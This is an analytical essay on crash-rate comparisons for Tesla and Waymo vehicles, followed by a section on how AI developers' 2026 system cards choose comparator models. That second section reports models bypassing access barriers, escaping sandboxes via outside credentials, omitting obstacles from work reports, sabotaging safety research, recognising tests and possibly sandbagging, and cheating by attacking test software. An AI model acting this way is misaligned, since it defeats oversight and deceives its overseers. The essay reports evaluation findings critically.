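The calculation needs a crash rate for each kind of road, which Tesla's reports at the time did not give. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used two other studies to fill this gap for the eleven quarters from July 2018 to March 2021. He compared Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. He took the share of miles on fast roads from a study of 25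 Teslas, which found 93% for Autopilot and 30% for other driving. He took the difference in risk between roads from a much larger study, which recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars. They crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the highway as on it, and did 28% of their driving on highways.

In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Tesla's figures imply 23.9 crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles. If the highway rate is *f* and the rate on other roads is 2.01*f*, then 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9, so *f* is about 22.3 and the rate on other roads is about 44.9. At the national mix, with 28% of miles on highways, Autopilot's rate would have been 38.6. The same adjustment raises the rate for the other Teslas only from 48.8 to 49.5, because their mix was already close to the national one. Autopilot's lead that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters it shrinks from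 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot's adjusted crash rate is higher than that of the other Teslas.

This result depends heavily on the 2.01 ratio, which covers a broad class of crashes. In the same study, the rate of airbag crashes, which are closer to what Tesla counts, was about the same on both kinds of road, so using that ratio would remove the need for a correction. But the study recorded only about nine airbag crashes, too few to rely on. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calculates from Tesla's later figures that serious collisions are 2.97 times as frequent off the highway. Using a ratio of three in Goodall's method would turn Autopilot's 10% lead into a deficit of nearly 20%. Road type therefore probably explains most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over other Teslas in those years, but nobody outside Tesla can say whether it explains all of it.

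### Airbags, tow trucks and drivers

Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or another restraint deploys. The US average it uses for comparison counts vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed, apparently including vehicles that were driven away. Many cars need a tow after a crash too mild to set off an airbag.

A Reuters investigation of May 2026, which Carrier Management (2026) republished, estimated the size of this mismatch. Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan, a former statistician at the federal road safety regulator, recalculated for Reuters the claim that Teslas using driver assistance go ten times farther between crashes. When he counted airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison, the figure fell to about three times.

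Tesla explains its choice of database by comparing three federal sources. One covers all crashes reported to the police, about 72% of which damage only property, and another covers only fatal crashes. The third, the tow-away data, lies in between in severity and matches Tesla's own count best. The choice is reasonable, but the tow-away data also record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have used them to count the same kind of crash as in its own figures.

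Teslas are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years against 12.8 for all US vehicles, and most carmakers have added automatic braking and blind-spot warnings in the years between. A survey of 424 Tesla owners found almost none under 25, the age group with the highest crash rate in Goodall's data, and nearly half between 55 and 74. Goodall estimated that Tesla's crash rates would be about 11% higher if its drivers had the same age distribution as US drivers overall.

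These corrections can be combined very roughly. Benedetti's recalculation cuts a ratio of nine to about three. Goodall's adjustment for road type raises Autopilot's crash rate by a factor of 1.6, which lowers the ratio to 1.9, and the adjustment for age lowers it to 1.7. The last two adjustments come from older data, and the corrections may overlap. Still, the remaining 1.7 includes the effects of newer cars and human supervision as well as any effect of the software.

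Supervision is the hardest part to correct for, because a crash rate for Autopilot measures the driver and the system together. When the driver prevents a crash, the system's record improves. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a highway, which is riskier than cruising in a lane, so some of the hardest driving is counted as manual. Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, and says this allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take over. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A longer window would include more crashes that the system started, but also some that it had nothing to do with.

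### Tesla's reports since November 2025

In November 2025 Tesla replaced Autopilot in the comparison with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets but still needs an attentive driver. It also separated highway miles from other miles, and claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. Both changes address part of the exposure-mix problem, but the comparison still sets crashes that deploy airbags against crashes that require a tow truck.

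The baseline has moved since then. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* gives Tesla's earlier estimate for the average US driver as 699,000 miles per major collision. By February 2026 it was 660,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Customers Drive Over 8B Miles With FSD, Still Trailing Waymo Driver*, and that change alone makes any Tesla figure look 6% better. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* sets out the October 2026 update, which covers 9.48 billion FSD miles in North America and 1,579 major collisions:

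| Comparison set | Miles per major collision | FSD (6,006,200 miles) goes |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times as far |
| Teslas from before 2014, without those features | 845,915 | 7.1 times as far |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 660,164 | 9.1 times as far |

Tesla advertises the factor of nine, but it calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars "the most direct and statistically valid" one, and that comparison gives a factor of three. Dividing nine by Benedetti's factor of three also gives three, if Benedetti's factor still holds.

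Even the threefold gap partly reflects differences in where the miles are driven. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's newsletter, reports that 42% of FSD miles were off the highway in the October report, up from 36% a year earlier. If manual Tesla drivers still do 70% of their miles off the highway, as in Goodall's data, and those miles are three times as risky as highway miles, the gap falls to about 2.3. For highways alone, Koopman compared 8.9 million miles per crash with FSD to 5 million without it, using the November 2025 report, a ratio of 1.8. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* reports 40% fewer collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas in Australia and New Zealand, a ratio of 1.7.

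Some outside evidence supports a real safety benefit. Zurich Australia now offers cheaper premiums to drivers who use FSD, and an insurer loses money if it underestimates their risk. But the discount might reflect the kind of driver who uses the system.

Tesla calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable", though it is fairly open about some of the weaknesses in the comparison. It says that police never hear of about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes, and that such gaps could make its US average too high or too low. The federal data have no usable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla used the split from its own manually driven fleet. Its "US average" for highways is therefore an estimate based partly on data from Teslas.

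Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees. Besides the age of the cars and the tow-away problem, he objects that Tesla learns of crashes by radio link from the car, so a crash bad enough to destroy the transmitter may never be counted. He says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla reported receiving no data. He concludes that nobody can tell from the report whether FSD makes driving safer or more dangerous. Reuters asked eleven traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's methods, and ten called the result misleading marketing. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

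In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), objects to the mismatched crash outcomes, the newer cars, the five-second window and the reliance on automatic reports. It cites Reuters and Koopman for most of this, so it adds political pressure more than evidence. Its most useful point is that NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and lets Tesla redact the details of its crashes as confidential business information. An outsider would need the miles and the crash details, broken down by road type and by whether the system was on, to settle the dispute.

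### Driverless Waymo cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. No supervising driver therefore lowers its crash rate by stepping in to help or by switching the system off when the road gets difficult.

Waymo also builds its human benchmark differently, starting from an outcome that is recorded in much the same way for its cars and for human drivers, such as an airbag deployment or an injury. It takes the human rate for that outcome from the places where its cars operate and adjusts it for the types of road and neighbourhood they drive through. It then multiplies that rate by its own mileage to get the number of such crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, and compares this with its own number, regardless of who was at fault.

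Against these benchmarks, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, 82% fewer with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure made headlines in September 2026, including Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo also gives the difference as a count of 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies that about 58 were expected and 3 happened. Three more would lower the figure to about 90%. The airbag figure is less sensitive to a few extra crashes, because it is based on roughly 435 expected crashes and 78 that happened.

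*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, is particularly useful because a company that builds its own benchmark, however carefully, is still evaluating itself. The study used the reports that companies must file with NHTSA for automated cars. These reports are hard to compare with human crash data because the companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported. One federal report, for example, covered a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

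The researchers merged duplicate records, which reduced 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 incidents. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two with too little information, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known name. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged that 22% of the incidents met this standard.

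For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years. They left out highways because driverless Waymo cars did not use them during that period. Waymo was the only company whose crash rate the study could calculate, because the others do not publish enough mileage data.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The overall figure therefore depends partly on Phoenix's share of the miles driven, which was about half in 2024.

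The human rate in the study is about one crash per 250,000 miles. Against a commonly quoted national figure of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, Waymo's crash rate would be only about 36% lower. Matching the driving conditions therefore helps Waymo, as it should, because city streets are harder to drive on than the average US road, whereas it made Autopilot's comparison with human drivers less favorable.

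The crash definition is still uneven, since the study compares human-driver crashes that people reported with Waymo crashes that three researchers thought people would report. But the gap would close only if Waymo had about 200 qualifying crashes instead of 64, and the researchers are unlikely to have misjudged well over a hundred. Other limits matter more. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the data stop at the end of 2024 and don't cover highways. The study also did not adjust for the age of the cars or the time of day, so part of Waymo's lead might come from comparing new cars with old ones, the same objection that Tesla faces.

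Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of MIT in February as writing that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". The IIHS study provides much of the answer for Waymo on city streets. However, its human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver would want a stricter benchmark.

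### Critics' multiples for Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in each car. By November the cars had covered about 500,000 miles and had nine reported crashes, or one per 55,000 miles. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* gives the crash rate as three times the human rate in its headline and nine times in its text. The higher figure counts only police-reported human crashes. The lower one appears to come from a human rate of one crash per 200,000 miles, which includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives a ratio of 3.6. Boshouwers's *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* rounds the same ratio up to four.

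By mid-January 2026 the count had risen to 14, a number that Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took from federal reports, in an estimated 800,000 miles. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, gives multiples of both four and eight. With the other human rates already mentioned, the range is wider still:

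| Human crash rate | Miles per crash | Robotaxis crash |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, with an estimate of unreported ones | 200,000 | 3.5 times as often |
| Minor collisions, by Tesla's estimate | 229,000 | 4.0 times as often |
| Police-reported, on city streets in the IIHS study | about 250,000 | 4.4 times as often |
| Police-reported, nationwide | 500,000 | 8.8 times as often |
| Major collisions, by Tesla's estimate | 699,000 | 12.2 times as often |

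The last row is unfair because it compares every robotaxi crash, however minor, with only those human crashes bad enough to need a tow truck. The figure of eight or nine has a milder version of the same fault. The 14 crashes include two in which a car backed into an object at 1 or 2 mph, which few drivers would call the police about, and one in which a bus and a stationary Tesla collided.

If only 22% of the robotaxi crashes were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS sample, about three would remain, or one per 260,000 miles, which is no worse than the human rate on city streets. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just before the service began. In early 2026, only Tesla and the regulator could check, because Tesla had redacted the descriptions that the IIHS researchers would have needed. The safety monitors presumably also prevented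 some crashes, so even a rate equal to that of human drivers would not mean that the software drove as well as humans do.

In July 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" has no fixed meaning, and the distance is so short that, by Tesla's own estimate of the US average, an ordinary driver would have a better than even chance of covering it without a major collision.

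The company's first robotaxi safety report, in October, has a better sample. According to a Russian news report, *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), the robotaxis drove 5 million km with no injuries or airbag deployments, while human drivers would have had an estimated nine injuries and four airbag crashes. If four is the right expectation, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no airbag crashes only about 2% of the time. But Motorhead, using the federal reports, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to the end of September, including one that sent someone to hospital. Unless the two sources cover different cars or define an injury differently, one of them is wrong.

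## Which models appear beside a new one in AI system cards

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, its own model from two months earlier. "Better aligned" means that Astra more reliably does what its developer and users intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the launch, compares Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models. Someone choosing between Astra and a rival's model can learn from it that Astra improved on several tests, but not which model is safer.

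### What a system card contains and what it can compare

AI developers publish the detailed results in a system card, a report that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or model report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, factual errors, deception and dangerous skills such as finding security flaws. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long.

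Most scores in these reports mean little without a comparison. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model respects a barrier it meets during office work, such as an "access denied" message. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs. That is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 64%, but it would probably look poor compared with a careful human assistant.

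The previous model is the easiest comparator to use fairly, because the developer owns both models and can run them through the same test with the same settings. It can also switch off safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, to see how the models themselves behave. The result shows whether the new model got better or worse on that test, but not whether either model is good enough. A poor predecessor is easy to beat, just as 2019 was an easy year for Amazon to improve on. Comparing with an even older model gives a longer trend but may hide a recent setback.

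Customers are likely to want to know how a new model compares with a rival's, but a developer can seldom test both under equal conditions. A comparison with human experts gives a sense of what a model's skill means in practice, but the result depends on which experts take part. Finally, a developer can compare the model with a fixed threshold, usually from its safety framework, which is its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A threshold shows whether the model needs stronger safeguards, regardless of how other models perform.

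Two of these comparators can give opposite impressions of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states in one sentence that the risk from misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, is "very low" but higher than for previous Sonnet models. The rating alone would reassure readers who might worry if they saw only the increase.

### The comparators in the latest cards

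The table shows which models the three developers compared with their new ones in safety tests. Prompt injection means hiding malicious instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside.

| New model (2026) | Safety test | Models beside it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Harmful requests | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 |
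| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt injection | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Deceiving the user | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Leaving known obstacles out of reports | GPT-6 Astra |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Harmful requests | Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Harmful requests | Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Prompt injection | Opus 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | Escaping from a sandbox | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 |
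| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Several, including sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro |

None of these comparators is a rival's model. The details for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and *Gemini 4 Argon* by thezvi, a commentator who reviews each new card at length. Those for Mythos 5.2 come from a Help Net Security news report, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

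Companies usually compare a new model with the one before it, so the comparator changes with each release. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, used GPT-6 Astra as the comparator. This rule is neutral in the sense used here, because the choice doesn't depend on the results, and it doesn't always make the new model look better. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than its predecessor at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training, and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in its opening summary that the model did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

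When the comparison model changes every few months, small declines can add up unnoticed. Anthropic described Opus 5.5's results on its standard safety tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5, with a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests. That is a fair summary of one release, but if the rate fell by half a point with each of six releases, Anthropic could accurately call each decline slight even though the total decline would be three points.

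Readers can't easily add up the changes reported from one card to the next. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test questions change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Even within one card, the figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI first released. OpenAI also retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum on them. These changes are sensible, since a test that every model passes can't measure progress, but someone who wants to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.5 would need OpenAI to test both again.

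### Tests built from the old model's mistakes

A new model can beat its predecessor on a test without being safer if the test was designed around earlier models' weaknesses. OpenAI built its main test of harmful requests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Its jailbreak test used prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat past GPT models.

Suppose two equally safe models each respond badly to 50 of 1,000 prompts, and 20 of those prompts are the same for both. If a developer builds a test from the old model's 50 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 60%, because it responds safely to 30 of the 50. Both score 95% on the full thousand. In practice the old model would score somewhat above 0%, because models don't give the same answer every time, but the test would still favour the new one. Associated Builders and Contractors had the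 reverse problem when it picked its top performers by their results and then compared them with an average.

OpenAI says that the lower jailbreak scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because of how the prompts were made, and that they don't represent ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which tests whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the kinds it was trained on. This precaution is useful, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage if the attacker aimed its prompts at them.

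A test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, avoids most of this difficulty. It used 1,810 prompt-injection attacks from contests held up to April 2026, before either model came out. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. In OpenAI's own test of the same weakness, which counts single attacks, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The rate of successful attacks therefore fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's test, compared with about threefold in Gray Swan's. Both tests support the claim of progress, but Gray Swan's is the better measure of progress against a persistent attacker.

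When a new model has several predecessors, the choice of which to compare it with also matters. OpenAI tested whether its models could work in realistic office software without causing unintended harm, such as leaking data or making unapproved purchases. It reported results for all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna), with and without written instructions on when to ask the user for permission. Users get those instructions by default.

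| Comparison model | Harmful outcomes without the instructions | Multiple of Astra's 3.4% | Harmful outcomes with the instructions | Multiple of Astra's 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 5.8 | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 5.5 | 8.0% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 4.0 | 5.7% | 1.9 |

Astra has the lowest rate in every comparison, but its lead over Terra with the default instructions is about a third of its lead over Sol without them. On data leaks under the default instructions, Astra and Terra are nearly level, at 4.5% and 4.6%. OpenAI's summary of the launch mentions only Sol, presumably because Astra replaces it. The full table is in the card, but readers of the summary see one of the larger gaps.

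### Sandbox escapes and the two meanings of "previous"

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from it, so a well-behaved model had to accept failure. Help Net Security's headline refers to "less sandbox-breaking behavior", and by Anthropic's figures this is true against all four of the older models. The size of the improvement varies a great deal, however:

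| Older model | How often it used credentials or files outside the sandbox | Multiple of Mythos 5.2's 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 12.6 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 6.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 1.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 1.1 |

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be chance. Whether Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 is the right comparator depends on what "previous" means. Mythos 5.1 is the previous model in the same line, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) uses it to compare speed. Opus 5.5 is more recent, having come out three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Someone replacing Mythos 5.1 with the new version gets a large improvement, while someone moving from Opus 5.5 gets roughly the same behaviour from a more capable model. Anthropic published all five results, so both users can find the comparison that applies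 to them.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a new model recognises tests more often than the old one and behaves better when it does, part of its measured improvement won't carry over to real use. Giving both models the same test doesn't solve this problem, because the new model is more likely to recognise it as a test.

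In thezvi's reading, Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon compares the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always compares favorably. The clearest case, according to thezvi, is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

Either model would be a defensible comparator. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the more recent, released in September 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February, but a reader might reasonably see a large new model as the successor to the last Pro. Choosing between them separately for each test is harder to defend. Suppose chance alone decided how Argon and the two Gemini models ranked on each test. Argon would beat a comparator fixed in advance half the time, but it would beat at least one of the two in two-thirds of tests, because it would lose to both only when it ranked last. Over 30 tests,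 a developer free to choose could therefore expect to report about 20 wins instead of 15.

That freedom only partly explains why the new model never loses a comparison. thezvi also describes Argon as much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in nearly every respect, with excellent resistance to prompt injection, so most of the improvements are probably real. Reporting results for both older models in every row would settle the question with little extra work.

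### Simula's analysis of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares Anthropic's card of June 2026 with four of its earlier cards and others from OpenAI and Google. The researchers, led by Michael Riegler, assessed how open and checkable the reporting was and did not test the models.

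Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports declines in several areas of safety. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to evaluate its behaviour. The model and its safeguards also became less effective against prompt injection, and it handled self-harm less well. Simula writes that Anthropic reported these declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and calls this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

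Simula found the declines in Anthropic's own document, so its criticism is about how prominently Anthropic reported them. It's hard to say how serious the sevenfold increase is, because Simula's summary leaves out the underlying rates, which could have gone from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Still, most people who open a document this long read its summary and perhaps a few tables, so what the summary puts first matters a good deal.

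Later cards put more of the bad news in their summaries. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the results of the company's standard safety tests as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. The summary for Opus 5.5 goes further, naming the subjects on which the model got worse and stating that, of the models Anthropic tested as agents in coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests least often. There is no sign that Simula's criticism prompted this change.

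Simula also found that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors'. Simula was discussing benchmark scores, which mostly measure capability, so the finding is consistent with the absence of rivals from the safety tests in the table above. Anthropic also discloses more than the other two about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training and scores too high as a result, but it has stopped publishing some details that it used to give. Whether Anthropic looks open on contamination therefore depends on whether it is compared with its rivals or with its own past disclosures.

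The companies shared many of these weaknesses. Simula found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results because those results depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. The researchers say these problems affect the whole frontier industry. Three companies are a small sample for such a broad conclusion, although they are among the most important.

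### Thresholds that lean on the last model

A fixed threshold should not depend on which predecessor a company chooses for comparison, and sometimes it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra was "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability under the company's framework. Reaching that level triggered stricter safeguards, which a comparison of the two models' behaviour would not have done. A rating on a fixed scale can also reflect evidence from outside the tests. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in its cybersecurity testing.

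The line is less firm in biology. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while one at CB-2 could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

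This is reasonable for one release. If a weakness kept the last model below the threshold and the new model still has it, the new model is probably below the threshold too. But if the argument "not much better than the last one" is used for every release, small gains can add up until a model crosses the threshold. With gains of 10% per release, the eighth model after the first would be more than twice as capable as the first (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next card, thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold. A score fixed in advance would show how far each model is from the threshold, whatever its predecessor scored.

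Another dispute over Mythos 5.2 shows that people can still disagree when a threshold is numerical. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had found that AI was not causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its own research. In November METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a somewhat different internal model, but thezvi argues that, given this estimate, nobody can be confident that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold. The central estimate of 1.9 is so close to the threshold of 2 that the uncertainty matters more than the estimate itself. The speedup is also measured against how fast Anthropic's researchers would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe.

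### Human baselines and the biology tests

CB-2 is defined partly by comparison with people, since a model can replace rare experts only if it can do what they do. The result of such a comparison depends on which people the developer tested and how. A model that answers 60% of a set of laboratory questions correctly would outscore doctoral students who average 50%, but not specialists who average 75%. The students might also outscore the model if they had a week and a search engine instead of an hour and no internet.

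*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov, Dev and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI research and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm claims about differences between people and models. Comparisons of executives' pay have much the same problem. "Human level" refers to a peer group, and nobody can tell whether its members were the right ones without a description of them.

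STREAM, a reporting standard for tests like Anthropic's biology and chemistry trial of Mythos 5.2, asks developers to describe any human participants and their working conditions. Anthropic's description, which thezvi quotes, shows how much this helps. Anthropic reports that participants used the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Of the 16 people in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare earths group said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

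At eight hours a day, 15 working days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the time limit. The figure is an estimate of how long people would have taken without the model, not a measured human baseline. Participants who have just had expert help cannot easily judge how they would have managed alone, and the graders judged different submissions for each model. The 15 days may mean that Mythos 5.2 saved people more time than Opus 5.5 did, or that it encouraged them to submit longer and more elaborate work. Giving a second group the same task without the model would provide firmer evidence, though qualified people are scarce and their time is expensive.

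The trial also shows why time saved shouldn't be the only measure. No submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of phage experts. Anthropic found that the model was good at searching the literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered, a weakness that a comparison of hours would not show.

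Different testers can also disagree about the same pair of models. OpenAI's biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on one group of questions and small gains on another. Of two outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. Two leading experts thought the new model was weak overall at coming up with threats. One explanation, which thezvi favours, is that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. A simpler one is that the testers tested different biology skills.

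### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The same model can get very different scores depending on the test harness, which is the software, tools and settings used to run it on a test. The harness determines, for example, how much of a long task is still in the model's input when it chooses its next move.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that measures how efficiently a model learns compared with humans. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its launch in September. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

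Both scores belong to Astra, so the 37.2-point difference can't be due to the model. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for comparing Astra with a rival. If a table put Astra's 99.9% beside a rival's score on the Standard harness, up to 37.2 points of the gap could come from the software. The higher figure is still a true score, and a customer who buys Astra with OpenAI's software may well care more about what the two can do together. A fair comparison on that basis would let each rival use its own software too.

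Outsiders who summarise results tend to have room for only one number. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns developers' reports on 28 models into trading cards, gives Astra 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3. A headline on the news site The Next Web attributed that score to the harness, not the model. A reader who saw only the trading card would probably attribute it to Astra itself.

Settings affect safety results too. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a very hard hacking puzzle and can cheat by attacking the surrounding test software. The system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, but OpenAI's launch page gives 48%. A different effort setting would be the obvious explanation. Astra never cheated this way, so which figure is used makes little difference to the conclusion here,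 but a gap of seven points could decide a closer comparison.

### Why rivals are missing from the safety tests

Developers readily name rivals when they compare capabilities. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google's launch figures compared Argon with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in coding, science and office work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The expense of running a rival's model therefore can't be the whole reason developers leave it out of safety tests.

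Limited access is a better reason for leaving out rivals' models. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests with the outer safeguards switched off, to see what the model itself would do, but it can't switch off Anthropic's safeguards. When those on Claude Fable block a request about hacking or biology, Anthropic serves an answer from an older Opus model instead. A rival that sent Fable dangerous requests would therefore be testing Anthropic's filters and an Opus model as well as Fable. That may be the right test for a customer, but the results wouldn't be comparable with OpenAI's figures for its own model without outer safeguards.

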